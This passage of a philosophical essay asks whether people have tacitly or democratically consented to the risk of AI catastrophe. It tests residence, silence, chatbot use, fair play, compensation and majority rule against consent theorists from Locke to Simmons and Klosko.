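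A defender of AI development might reply that Locke's test depends on what the man wants, and so on what he would do if the door were open, whether or not anyone unlocks it. Likewise, one could ask whether people would stay on an Earth with advanced AI if they and everyone they love could move to an otherwise identical planet without it. Many might well stay for the medicines and wealth. The question is sensible, but it concerns hypothetical consent. Puryear needs such claims only to show that people stay in their country voluntarily, and then treats their actual staying as the consent. In the AI case, the fact that people stay on Earth adds nothing to the claim about what they would choose.

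### Building a way out

Otsuka thinks that political authority requires each person's free, rational and informed consent. In his view, living under a government does not show such consent today and will do so only after major reforms. Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, proposes that everyone should be able to get a plot of land out of a fair share of the world's resources and declare it a one-person state. Hume's dissenter could then move to that plot instead of having to jump into the ocean.

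Otsuka concedes that this only weakens Hume's objection, since for many people no amount of land would make life alone nearly as good as life in society. They would also need a wide range of societies to choose from, and enough resources to move between them and flourish. He thinks this would require a confederation of small, self-governing cities, towns and regions. If people who had all these options stayed where they were, we could fairly infer that they weren't just resigned to staying.

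This is a good answer on behalf of Hume's artisan, but it wouldn't help with AI. A thousand cities could each have a different AI policy and all still be exposed to whatever the most reckless of them built. Simmons similarly complains that nobody can avoid living in some state, and that all states make much the same core demands. Hume observed that even people who left to settle an uninhabited region would find that their prince still claimed them as subjects, though a prince can be persuaded to drop his claim, while nobody can exempt people from a global risk.

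Chris Bertram's blog post *Libertarianism without inequality (5)* (2003) discusses Otsuka's theory. Otsuka replied in the comments that actual states systematically violate people's right not to be governed without their consent. He thinks only extreme practical necessity could excuse this. He compares it to removing someone's kidney without permission, which would be legitimate if it were the only way to stop a disease from killing millions. An AI developer might make the same plea, pointing to all the people AI could save. Whether or not the plea is good, it abandons the claim that people have consented. It is also harder to defend than taking one person's kidney to save millions, because an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including the people the technology was meant to save.

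Harry Beran, another consent theorist, thought that states could require people to consent or leave. He also suggested a dissenters' territory for people who refuse, and a right to secede for minorities concentrated in one area. George Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, rejects these and several other reforms. A dissenters' territory, he argues, would have every disadvantage of emigration plus a stigma, and Beran said little about what living there would be like. Secession would help only people whose neighbours mostly wanted to secede too. These reforms face a more basic problem with AI, because a dissenters' territory would have to be somewhere a superintelligence couldn't reach, and a region that seceded would change its government without reducing its exposure to the risk.

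Klosko objects to consent-or-leave mainly because it is coercive. Beran had argued that a promise can bind even if the alternative is terrible. For example, a patient with a fatal illness promises to obey a hospital's rules in return for treatment, and an innocent woman charged with murder promises a lawyer a large fee. Klosko agrees that both promises bind, but only because the hospital didn't cause the illness and the lawyer didn't bring the charge. If an agent of the hospital had infected the patient with a virus that only this hospital could cure, and the hospital then demanded half his income for life, his promise would be void. Klosko calls this requirement "independence", meaning that those who receive a promise must not have created the predicament to obtain the promise. A state that tells an 18-year-old to consent or leave fails this test because it creates the predicament itself.

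AI developers partly pass this test. They didn't invent cancer, so someone who agreed to bear a risk in return for a cure would be like Beran's patient. They do create the risk of AI catastrophe, but not to extract anybody's agreement, so they aren't much like the hospital that spreads the virus. A more telling difference is that someone who rejects the developers' bargain still bears the risk and may also go without the cure, while a patient who rejects the hospital's rules is left with the illness he already had.

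The milder reforms that Klosko discusses let dissenters stay. Michael Walzer proposed that people who declined full citizenship could live as "resident aliens at home", with no political rights but with lighter military duties. Other schemes would deprive dissenters of public services. But a state can't easily protect some residents from invasion or disorder without protecting the rest, so dissenters would get this protection without having agreed to support it. Klosko fears that so many people would choose to become dissenters that society could collapse.

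The risk of AI catastrophe is like national defence in that nobody can impose it only on the people who agree to it. Klosko worried that too many people would refuse to contribute to defence, because they would still be protected without paying. But people who refused the risk of AI would still bear it, for the sake of a benefit they might not want. Since refusing would not protect them, even those who strongly objected might not bother to refuse.

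### A power to halt or delay

If people can't leave a risk, the only way to free them from it is to stop others from creating it. For a global technological risk, the equivalent of Locke's unoccupied land would therefore be a power to halt or delay the technology.

Klosko comes close to this problem when he discusses the harshest reform, which he calls "Hobbes's choice". The state would withdraw police protection from anyone who refused to consent. To avoid coercing them, it would have to leave them as free to defend themselves as they would be with no state at all. That freedom would include forming vigilante groups and launching pre-emptive attacks, which no government can tolerate. Klosko finds both coercing them and allowing them this freedom unacceptable.

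AI raises the same dilemma, because people could defend themselves only by stopping companies from building dangerous systems. If governments neither stop the companies nor let people do it, people have no effective way to refuse the risk. If governments let each person stop the companies, everyone has a veto, and the result is the society of stalemates that Hansson warned about.

A veto also affects other people more than an exit does. When Locke's landowner emigrates, his neighbours keep their government, but a person who halts AI takes it away from everyone, including people with diseases it might have cured. This is a good reason not to give individuals a veto. It is also a reason to prefer a power to delay AI over a permanent ban. Some patients would still die waiting, but a delay usually does less harm than a ban, and people can decide again when they know more about the risk.

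Plato's *Crito* suggests how to arrange such a choice. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens claiming that any citizen, once he had grown up and seen how the city worked, could take his property and go wherever he liked, so those who stayed had agreed to obey. Simmons finds this much more plausible than Locke's version, because the Athenian had a definite occasion to choose.

People would need a comparable occasion to decide about AI before anyone built a superintelligence, because afterwards it might be too late to refuse. A decision to halt would have to bind every developer capable of building one, since stopping a single company would leave people exposed to the risk from its competitors. Halting should also not require people to give up things they already have. If a government announced that halting AI would mean closing the hospitals, a vote to go ahead would be little better evidence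 of consent than the choice to climb Otsuka's tree.

If people had such a power and knowingly declined to use it, that would be real evidence that many of them accepted the risk, unlike the mere fact that they live on Earth. But the power would be collective, so it would be a poor substitute for Locke's individual right to leave. If all the world's adults voted and 60% chose to go ahead, the other 40% would have expressly refused. Nobody could claim that this minority had tacitly consented, but they would still be exposed to the risk.

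## When does silence count as agreement?

People who cannot leave can still object, so someone may argue that humanity has accepted the risk of AI catastrophe because most people have never objected to it. Silence does sometimes bind people. Simmons describes a company board whose chairman, Jones, ends a meeting by proposing to hold the next one, with mandatory attendance, on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday. Jones asks for objections and hears none. The members' silence gives him the right to move the meeting and obliges them to attend on Tuesday.

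Their silence binds them because they knew that Jones was asking and how he would interpret silence. Any of them could easily have objected, so their silence was an answer. Even a member who privately hates Tuesdays has consented. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, Simmons distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval, and thinks the attitude is irrelevant to what people owe.

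### Five conditions

Simmons thinks silence counts as agreement only under five conditions. It must be perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person must be aware of this, so someone who slept through the question has not agreed. There must be a definite and reasonably long period for objections, and the person must know how to object and when the period ends. If any of these conditions fails, her silence may mean only that she misunderstood the situation, how to object or how long she had.

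The fourth condition is that objecting must be reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose traditions let members object only by turning a perfect back handspring. The fifth is that objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector, as it would if Jones were also the local magistrate and sent objectors to prison. If Jones asked anyone with an objection to cut off an arm at the elbow, he would violate both conditions. But a member who keeps quiet to avoid ordinary awkwardness, such as Jones refusing him a lift to the station, has still consented.

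Simmons expects some resistance to the fifth condition, because one could say that frightened members do consent but that their consent doesn't bind them. He doesn't think much depends on the choice of description, since frightened people have taken on no obligation either way.

### Can people consent without meaning to?

Simmons also insists that people can't consent unintentionally. The philosopher Joseph Raz requires less. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, Raz thinks people consent when they act, or omit to act, in the belief that this will change what someone else may or must do. They must also believe that it will have this effect because they act with that belief, and that observers will understand this. Suppose a notice tells visitors that everyone who enters a park must follow certain rules. A visitor who reads it and walks in probably wants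 to enjoy the park and has no particular intention of taking on obligations, but Raz thinks she still consents to the rules.

On Raz's view, then, a defender of AI development wouldn't have to show that people kept quiet in order to accept the risk, only that they believed their silence would give developers permission. This is an easier test, but hardly anybody meets it either.

Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, drops even the belief requirement. He changes Simmons's example so that one board member is daydreaming when Jones clearly asks his question. Edward thinks it would be quite ordinary for someone to tell this member later that he consented by not objecting and now has to come. If so, Raz and Simmons are both wrong, because the daydreamer had no beliefs about his silence.

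The worry is that people could then acquire claims over our time, bodies and property without our knowing. Edward replies that we can protect ourselves with a different rule, which counts people as consenting only if they are responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer is responsible for his silence because he could have listened. He may even have agreed when he joined the board that his silence would count as consent, whatever he intended.

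One could object that the daydreamer has to attend because the board must settle its dates and he was at fault for not listening, not because he consented. But on either account, he is bound because he had a duty to pay attention. A farmer who has never heard of OpenAI has no duty to follow its announcements. Edward also allows that some commitments may be too serious to make by accident, and suggests that someone who believes in unintentional consent could still deny that it ever creates a duty to obey a government. Accepting a chance of human extinction seems at least as serious a commitment.

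### Freedom to dissent

Huemer counts silence after a question as one of four ways people might agree implicitly. The others are accepting a benefit, staying somewhere and taking part in something. Practical Ethics' *What social contract?* sets out four conditions he applies to all of them. People must have a reasonable way of opting out. Explicit dissent must block the implied consent. People must think that acting otherwise would keep them out of the arrangement. The obligations must be mutual, so that if one side fails to do its part, the agreement is void.

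The condition about explicit dissent is hard to reject. Anyone who infers agreement from conduct is guessing what a person would say, and there is no need to guess once she has said it. If the patient in the clinic stretches out her arm but says "don't", the nurse may not use the needle. According to *Beyond Government Authority*, a Cato Institute review of Huemer's book, he thinks explicit dissent also overrides hypothetical consent, which is more controversial.

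Silence, like staying in a town with a chemical plant, can count as consent only if doing otherwise would make a difference. If Jones had announced that the meeting would move to Tuesday whatever anybody said, he could not have inferred from the members' silence whether they agreed.

Philosophers often dismiss tacit consent to government as obviously implausible. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to rescue it by defining it as the absence of active dissent, whereas Locke defined it through residence. Cíbik thinks tacit consent can then be a key part of a theory of what makes governments legitimate. An obvious advantage of his definition is that it could distinguish between governments, since some face much more active dissent than others. The residence theory, as Simmons points out, seems to show that all governments are legitimate, since they all have residents.

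Silence could count as agreement only where people are free to dissent. Hume describes a usurper who faced no active dissent for ten years, although his subjects hated him. For silence to mean anything, people must at least know what they could object to, be able to object without fear of punishment, and have some chance of changing the outcome.

Di Nucci, in *Consent ain't anything*, takes a similar view of consent in general. He argues that the absence of dissent is enough, provided that people have access to dissent and are in a legitimate position to know what is at issue. For example, he thinks someone can consent to her bank's new terms of use without reading them or forming any opinion about them. This is probably the best model for people who have heard that AI might be dangerous and taken no interest. But Di Nucci denies that people who leave things to others consent to whatever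 those others do. Someone who lets a plumber repair the boiler without asking how he will do it still expects him to check with her before starting anything especially complicated or costly. By the same standard, an AI developer who discovered that its project might kill everyone would have to ask people before continuing.

### The conditions applied to AI

The risk of AI catastrophe does not fully meet any of these conditions.

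| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear occasion for consent (Simmons) | Unmet | Companies have announced their plans without asking the public to approve them. |
| Known period and means for objecting (Simmons) | Partly met | People in free countries know how to protest, but nobody has set a period or explained what would count as a refusal. |
| Known end point (Simmons) | Unmet | Nobody has named a date or a model after which it will be too late to object. |
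| Reasonably easy means (Simmons) | Partly met | Signing an online petition takes a minute, but not for someone without electricity. |
| No extremely harmful consequence of objecting (Simmons) | Partly met | Most people in democracies risk little by objecting, but people under repressive governments may risk prison. |
| Belief that one's conduct gives permission (Raz) | Unmet | Hardly anyone thinks that her silence permits a company to endanger her. |
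| Reasonable way of opting out (Huemer) | Unmet | People cannot escape the risk by going somewhere else. |
| Explicit dissent blocks implied consent (Huemer) | Unmet | Developers have carried on although some people have refused. |
| Belief that refusing would make a difference (Huemer) | Unmet | Most people have good reason to think that developers would go ahead anyway. |
| Mutual obligations (Huemer) | Unmet | Someone who thinks a developer has been careless cannot withdraw the permission she supposedly gave. |

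AI comes closest to meeting the conditions that objecting be easy and safe. But an objection has to respond to a question, and nobody has asked the public one. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. The public has therefore had some warning. But if Jones announced that he was going to sell the board members' cars and nobody replied, he still wouldn't have the right to sell them.

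The deadline for objecting to AI is also unclear. The board members had agreed once Jones had given them time to speak and closed the matter. If people can still object to AI, nobody can treat their silence so far as an answer, and if the deadline has passed, nobody told them. Developers improve their models step by step, so there may never be an obvious last moment to object, and a company might build a dangerous system before the public knows it is trying.

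A statement by AI developers' own employees suggests that an individual's objection would have done little to slow AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They thought AI could help create a dramatically better future, and they did not call for a halt. But they warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. If OpenAI's chief scientist thinks the means of slowing the field don't exist yet, a schoolteacher in Nairobi has little reason to think her objection would have slowed it.

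Objections may work indirectly, by persuading voters and legislators. If a government with enough power promised to act on them, silence would be a better sign of agreement, but only among people who knew of the promise and could take advantage of it.

### People have objected

In any case, people have not been silent. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". They are refusing for now but leaving open the possibility of agreeing later. The demand for public buy-in is close to a demand for consent. In its press release about the statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that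 companies are proceeding without "broad public consent".

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the statement attracted a broader group of signatories than any earlier open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in its October 2025 newsletter. An undated counter on the statement's website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters, from March 2026 or later, appears to give 134,015, although its layout leaves some doubt about which letter that number belongs to.

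Organisations have objected too. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026, reproduced in *Say No To Reckless AI*) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. This doesn't show that every teacher in the union objects, and a union can't consent to or refuse a lethal risk for its members merely by signing a document.

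A separate campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The online creators who lead it have more than 300 million subscribers combined, but subscribing to a science channel is not the same as signing its presenter's petition.

Street protests have been small. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a technology conference in September 2026. In November, hundreds marched through London for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, though Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the number at around 1,000. One marcher, who gave his name only as Chris, told Anadolu Agency that he was worried about an existential risk. Hundreds more marched in London on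 5 December. Some of them may not have been objecting to the risk of extinction, since the organisers also wanted to halt data centre expansion on environmental grounds.

### How many objectors would be enough?

An AI developer might reply that these numbers are tiny. Even 134,015 signatures are only about one for every 60,000 people on Earth. If people really objected to the risk, we might expect to hear from more of them.

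But we can infer little about the number of objectors from the number of signatures, because we don't know what share of objectors sign. If half the world objected, then about one objector in 30,000 has signed. If only 1% objected, then about one in 600 has. Both rates are believable, since many people have never heard of the statement, and many who have may think that signing it would change nothing. Opinion polls are a better guide to what people think, but even widespread approval in a poll would not show consent, just as liking a party doesn't count as voting for it.

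The small number of objectors would matter more if everyone else's silence were agreement, but most people have neither accepted nor refused the risk. Those who have signed or marched against it have refused it, however few they are, and one valid refusal disproves the claim that everyone has tacitly agreed. That doesn't mean one refusal should be enough to stop AI, because giving every objector a veto would bring back Hansson's society of stalemates.

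Consent theorists have had the same trouble with governments. They held that only a person's own consent can bind him, but some also wrote that the consent of a majority is enough. Simmons suggests a charitable way to reconcile the two claims, in which the founders of a society unanimously agree to form a government and each thereby accepts whatever form the majority then chooses. The majority's power over the minority comes from that unanimous agreement and does not extend to later generations. Simmons also mentions treating a government as legitimate only for the citizens who have consented to it, a solution that, as far as he knew, no classical consent theorist had tried. This is awkward but conceivable for governments, whereas nobody can confine the risk of AI catastrophe to the people who accept it.

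Someone who cares about a whole system's legitimacy rather than each person's consent can tolerate some objectors. In *Democratic legitimacy and social discontent*, Cíbik argues that even a fairly elected government can lack legitimacy if it doesn't have a minimal level of public acceptance. If a similar standard applied to AI, AI could meet it despite a few hundred marchers, but might not if a large majority were hostile. Any exact threshold between those would be arbitrary unless people had already accepted a procedure for setting it. If one board member objects to meeting on Tuesday, the others may still be able to outvote him, and he would have to attend because he accepted the company's rules when he joined, but the people AI endangers have never accepted any such rules.

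## Does using AI products mean accepting the risks of AI?

If any ordinary conduct amounts to tacit consent to the risks of AI, using a chatbot is the best candidate. It is a more definite act than keeping quiet or living in a technological society, because users open an account with a particular company and repeatedly ask its product for help.

### A billion users

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts paying subscribers in December at more than 100 million, or roughly one weekly user in twelve. The weekly figure may count people with several accounts or devices more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT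 users*. But even if a quarter of the count were duplicates, 900 million people would remain.

One can argue that people consent to the risks of AI by using AI products, as they do with other commercial risks. A woman who buys an airline ticket doesn't sign a statement about crashes, but she knows that aircraft occasionally crash, and the airline doesn't wrong her by exposing her to that risk. ChatGPT's users likewise deal directly with a company that creates the risk, and they can stop far more easily than citizens can leave their country. Some heads of AI companies have publicly warned that the technology could end in disaster, and hundreds of millions of people have kept using it.

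Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, answered this argument in 2024. She thinks that consent has to be informed and that much of the public doesn't know the downsides of AI systems, such as how much energy they use. She also thinks people often use technologies they would rather avoid. She is on the social network X only because people in her profession treat it as important, and many young people said in a survey that they wished nobody had invented social media, though they feel pressure to be on it. She also argues that consenting to a particular AI system doesn't mean consenting to the project of building a general-purpose machine that outstrips humans.

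Her first two points apply only to some users. A computer scientist who has read the warnings about AI and still uses ChatGPT daily knows the risks. Professional pressure is also usually not coercion. A journalist who avoids X may lose readers, but nobody has threatened her, and people can validly agree to things because refusing would set back their careers.

Samuel's last point matters most, because it holds even for well-informed users under no pressure. She contrasts the general-purpose machine with narrow AI, which does one job, such as translation. ChatGPT doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it already does many jobs and its developer hopes to build something much more powerful. But people who use ChatGPT have not thereby agreed to the development of that more powerful system, even if the developer sees the current product as preparation for it.

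The airline comparison has another flaw. A woman who doesn't buy a ticket won't be on board if the aircraft crashes, but if she deletes ChatGPT, an AI catastrophe remains as likely to kill her as before. Suppose she puts that chance at 10% and would give up every chatbot to eliminate it. She can only choose between a 10% chance of disaster with a chatbot and a 10% chance without one, so she may sensibly keep the chatbot. We can infer that she finds the product worth its price, but not that she accepts the risk in exchange for it.

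### Consent, funding and fairness

Treating use as consent also conflates three things, any of which a user might do without the others. She might consent to a risk to herself, help pay for a risk, or take benefits that oblige her, in fairness, to bear some of the burdens of producing them.

A man who asks a free chatbot which mushrooms are safe to eat, knowing that it makes mistakes, consents to a risk to himself. He has no duty to eat the mushrooms.

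A man who buys bread may be helping to pay for illegal fireworks that the baker stores next door to the man's house. He hasn't agreed to the risk of an explosion, and he owes the baker only the price of the bread. If he finds out about the fireworks and keeps buying, he may become partly responsible for the risk, especially to his neighbours. But he still hasn't given the baker permission to store them there, and he can tell the baker to move them while continuing to buy bread.

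A ChatGPT subscriber who worries about superintelligence provides perhaps a hundred-millionth of OpenAI's subscription income, and the company might fairly call her complaints hypocritical. But her complaints can still be right, and a developer that endangers her also endangers her children, who have never paid for its products.

Fairness can create obligations for people who have neither consented nor paid. Simmons describes a neighbourhood with polluted water whose residents vote to dig a well. One resident angrily refuses to take part. Once the others have dug and paid for the well, he takes water home from it every night. Simmons thinks he now owes a share of the work, even if he goes in daylight and shouts that taking the water doesn't mean he is joining the scheme.

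Simmons's example suggests a better argument for AI developers than the claim that users have consented. If users are like the man at the well, they may have to bear some of the burdens of AI whether or not they agreed to them.

### The principle of fair play

The man at the well violates the principle of fair play, which holds that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe it a fair share of its burdens. Simmons credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with the first concise statement of the principle. Hart thought that people who restrict their own liberty to run a joint enterprise according to rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs.

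The political philosopher John Rawls developed the idea in 1964. He required the scheme to be just and mutually beneficial, to depend on the cooperation of nearly everyone, and to cost each person some sacrifice or liberty. People must also be able to enjoy the benefits without doing their part, since otherwise nobody could take advantage of the others. Rawls also required a person to have *accepted* the benefits, whereas Hart mentioned only benefiting.

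The principle would help AI developers because people can incur obligations under it without realising. On Simmons's account, someone who doesn't know the moral consequences of an act can't consent by doing it, but she can still come to owe something by accepting a benefit. So it wouldn't matter that most users never thought about superintelligence when they signed up.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the principle altogether. In an example that Simmons quotes, your neighbours find a public address system and use it to broadcast music, news and funny stories. They assign each adult, including you, a day to run it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick denies that you have to take it, since you may have known all along that a year of other people's broadcasts was not worth a day of your time.

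Nozick considers requiring that each person gain more than she gives up by doing her share, but he thinks this isn't enough, because someone who barely gains shouldn't owe as much as an enthusiast. Simmons replies that a fair share can vary with the benefit, so a reluctant listener might owe an hour of broadcasting and an enthusiast a day and a half.

Simmons's main reply is that the listener has merely received a benefit, while the man at the well accepted one. To accept a benefit, someone must try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. In Simmons's example, a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent, so he receives a benefit without accepting it.

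He also distinguishes "readily available" benefits, which people can easily avoid, from "open" benefits, which they can avoid only by changing how they live. If Nozick's neighbours had put on shows in a rented building, anyone who went would have accepted the entertainment. A broadcast that fills the street is an open benefit, as is the safety police patrols provide. People accept open benefits only if they understand that a cooperative scheme provides them and believe they are worth the burden.

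This makes the principle much narrower than Hart and Rawls hoped. Simmons gives the example of Willie, who enjoys living in a neighbourhood that his neighbours keep beautiful but refuses to spend his weekends helping. Willie would rather have an ugly neighbourhood than do the work. Simmons thinks Willie is not a free rider, though many people would call him one, because he is no different from a travelling salesman who enjoys the same gardens all week. Nobody expects the salesman to weed them. For similar reasons, Simmons doubts that most citizens have accepted the benefits of government.

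Klosko, the critic of reformist consent theories, replies that we can presume people want goods that everyone needs, such as national defence and public order, because they could hardly live decent lives without them. He therefore thinks that people who receive such goods owe a fair share of the cost even if they did nothing to accept them, provided that the goods are worth the cost and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. This is plausible, since it would be odd to say about protection from invasion what Willie says about gardens.

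### Is AI development a cooperative scheme?

A chatbot is a readily available benefit, one that people have to go and get, so most users have accepted it in Simmons's sense. But accepting a benefit creates an obligation of fair play only if a cooperative scheme supplied it, and Simmons holds that people with no common plan or purpose and no awareness of cooperating do not form such a scheme. He doubts that even democratic states qualify, partly because citizens think of themselves as buying public services from a central authority with their taxes.

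ChatGPT's subscribers pay a company whose staff and investors expect to make money, and once they have paid, they owe it nothing more. Similarly, someone who buys a refrigerator doesn't owe the manufacturer a sacrifice on top of the price. People who use the free version look a little more like free riders, but OpenAI chose to offer it free.

The writers whose work went into training the models can more plausibly claim to have contributed without payment. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of exploiting "our collective intellectual property" for profit. If the writers' unpaid contribution creates a debt of fairness, the companies and their users owe it to the writers, and the companies gain no claim on anyone.

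Even if AI development were a cooperative scheme, exposure to catastrophe would be a strange burden for users to owe it. The burdens in the examples are contributions, since the neighbours' digging produces water and a day at the microphone produces entertainment. A user's exposure to the risk of extinction is a by-product, like smoke from a factory, and does nothing to keep ChatGPT running.

In a more careful version of the argument, the contribution people owe one another is perhaps to tolerate the risks of each other's projects, since the alternative is Hansson's society of stalemates. Motorists tolerate risk in roughly this way. They endanger each other about equally, and they all gain from being able to drive. With AI, however, a few companies endanger eight billion people, most of whom will never endanger anyone on a comparable scale.

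Anyone who thinks a country under attack can justly conscript people, knowing that many of them will die, must accept that a fair share of a scheme's burdens can include risking death. But a conscript is put in danger to protect his country, and if he dies, the people he was protecting may still live in safety, whereas an AI catastrophe would leave nobody to protect.

No one could adjust the burden to match the benefit either, as Simmons does with the broadcasts. Someone who gains very little from AI can't bear a correspondingly small share of the risk of human extinction, because extinction would kill her too.

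To use Klosko's argument, a developer would also have to show that AI supplies something as necessary as defence. Chatbots are far less necessary, since people lived decent lives without them until a few years ago. A vaccine that AI designed during a deadly pandemic might qualify. People who received it would then owe a share of the burden of producing it, but that obligation would not include accepting the risks of whatever its maker built next. Nobody has yet received the benefits of superintelligence, so nobody owes anything for them.

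The principle may be more useful against AI developers than for them. If several companies agreed to slow down until they knew how to build superintelligence safely, each would give up some profit and everyone would be safer. A company that joined the agreement and then used the others' restraint to overtake them would be a free rider, like the man at the well.

### A subscriber, an employee and a farmer

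Paying subscribers have closer dealings with OpenAI than most people do, so they are the company's best candidates for consent. OpenAI could add a clause to its terms of use in which subscribers explicitly accept the risk of AI catastrophe. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* warns of AI arrangements buried in "clauses no one reads", and a court would probably disapprove of finding this one there. But even if all 100 million subscribers read the clause carefully and signed, the company would lack permission from nearly 99% of humanity.

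An employee whose manager tells her to use ChatGPT may count towards the same total of 100 million. Faisal notes that this total includes business subscriptions, and that OpenAI has not said how many. In February 2026 OpenAI had reported more than nine million paying business users, according to a Chinese news brief, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The employee didn't choose the product and doesn't pay for it, and she may lose her job if she refuses to use it. If she now does more work for the same wage, her employer gets most of the benefit, whereas Simmons's kidnapped patient at least came out stronger. Many employees like the tools and would use them anyway, but the usage figures don't show which ones.

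A farmer who lives in a village without the internet and has never used AI receives at most open benefits, such as a better weather forecast on the radio. Simmons points out that Canadians benefit when Americans maintain the rule of law, but that this doesn't oblige Canadians to do their part in the American political community. The farmer has even less to do with a Californian AI company than Canadians have to do with the United States.

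Many people are in her position. By OpenAI's count, about seven billion people don't use ChatGPT in a given week, though some of them use its competitors. Even if using AI counted as consent to its risks, developers would need another justification for endangering people who don't use it.

### Paying people for the risk

One possible remedy is to give the farmer something in return. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence whether or not she consented. They argue that fairness therefore requires giving her, and everyone else exposed to the risk, a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

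They also propose a more general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when full compensation after the harm would be impossible, for example because the victims would be dead. They add that governments should apply it with care, because making innovators pay for the risks they create without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others could discourage useful experiments.

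If superintelligence made the world rich enough, sharing the benefits would be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone an income of $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. They suggest it might matter little whether an extremely rich state gave away 0.1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gave something.

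Paying people in advance would be much harder. If AI carries a 5% risk of killing everyone, and each life is valued at $1 million, far less than American regulators use, each person would be owed $50,000. For eight billion people, the total would be $400 trillion, about five times the world's output in 2017. Even that is probably too low, because people tend to demand disproportionately more for accepting larger risks. No AI company could pay this, so the compensation would have to come from the wealth that superintelligence might create.

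That means people would get paid only if the catastrophe didn't happen. The payment would be more like a share of the winnings from a bet someone else made with your life than like insurance, which pays out when things go wrong. The girl in Azerbaijan would also have to trust the winner to pay. A company that controlled a superintelligence might be powerful enough to break its promises, so she would need a way to bind it beforehand.

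A reliable promise to share the benefits would still make imposing the risk less unfair. If two developers create the same risk, and one shares the gains with everyone while the other keeps them, the second treats people worse. A large enough share might also strengthen the case for hypothetical consent by making people more likely to agree if asked, but it doesn't mean they have agreed. If the taxi driver promises each passenger $1,000 for a successful jump and then accelerates before anyone can answer, he still doesn't have their permission. Bostrom and colleagues argue only that fairness requires sharing benefits when people bear a risk regardless of consent.

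Compensation sometimes makes it acceptable to act without permission. In a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think he may do this as long as he pays the owner afterwards. But the hiker will die if he waits, he can't ask the owner, and money can replace the furniture. An AI developer can't replace the girl's life, and would have to show that the world faced a comparable emergency.

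Suppose the girl's parents cashed a cheque from a fund for sharing the benefits of AI. They would have borne the same risk if they had torn it up, so cashing it would show only that they wanted the money. For the payment to be part of a real agreement, the developer would have to make the offer before building the system and hold off if people refused. Even then, the girl is too young to agree for herself, so someone would have to decide for her, and the developer could hardly appoint itself to do so.

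## Can governments accept the risk for their people, and for everyone else?

The girl in Azerbaijan already has a government that makes some decisions about her safety, such as which medicines doctors may give her. Perhaps a government could also accept the risk of AI catastrophe on its people's behalf. In a democracy, the argument would be that citizens authorise a legislature by electing it, that the legislature could stop AI development but hasn't, and that the citizens have therefore authorised it through their representatives.

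Consent through elected governments is a more promising argument than inferring agreement from residence or from the use of a chatbot. Elections are public acts with a recognised purpose, and legislators can study a risk that most voters have no time to study. The argument also avoids Hansson's society of stalemates, because an outvoted minority has no veto. It is weak on how far a legislature's authority extends and on whether any legislature has used that authority to accept this risk.

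### Locke on majorities

Locke faced a similar problem, since he thought only a person's own consent could bind him but wanted governments that could act. In sections 95 to 99 of the *Second Treatise*, he argues that people who agree to form a community also agree to go along with its majority. A community is one body and can move in only one direction, so it has to go where the greater force, the majority, carries it. If members had to obey only the decisions they liked, they would be as free as before and their agreement would mean nothing. Unanimity is next to impossible, because illness and business keep many people away from any assembly and the rest disagree, so a community that required it would fall apart almost as soon as it formed.

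The comparison with a moving body is weak, because having the greater force doesn't give anyone the right to use it. The practical argument is better, and it applies to AI. A country can't both ban superintelligence and build it, so it needs some way to settle the matter when its citizens disagree.

Like Locke's legislature, the majority has only the power it needs to serve the purposes for which people united. Locke also allows a community to agree expressly to require more than a bare majority. Many countries require a supermajority to amend their constitutions, and a decision that might kill every citizen seems at least as serious.

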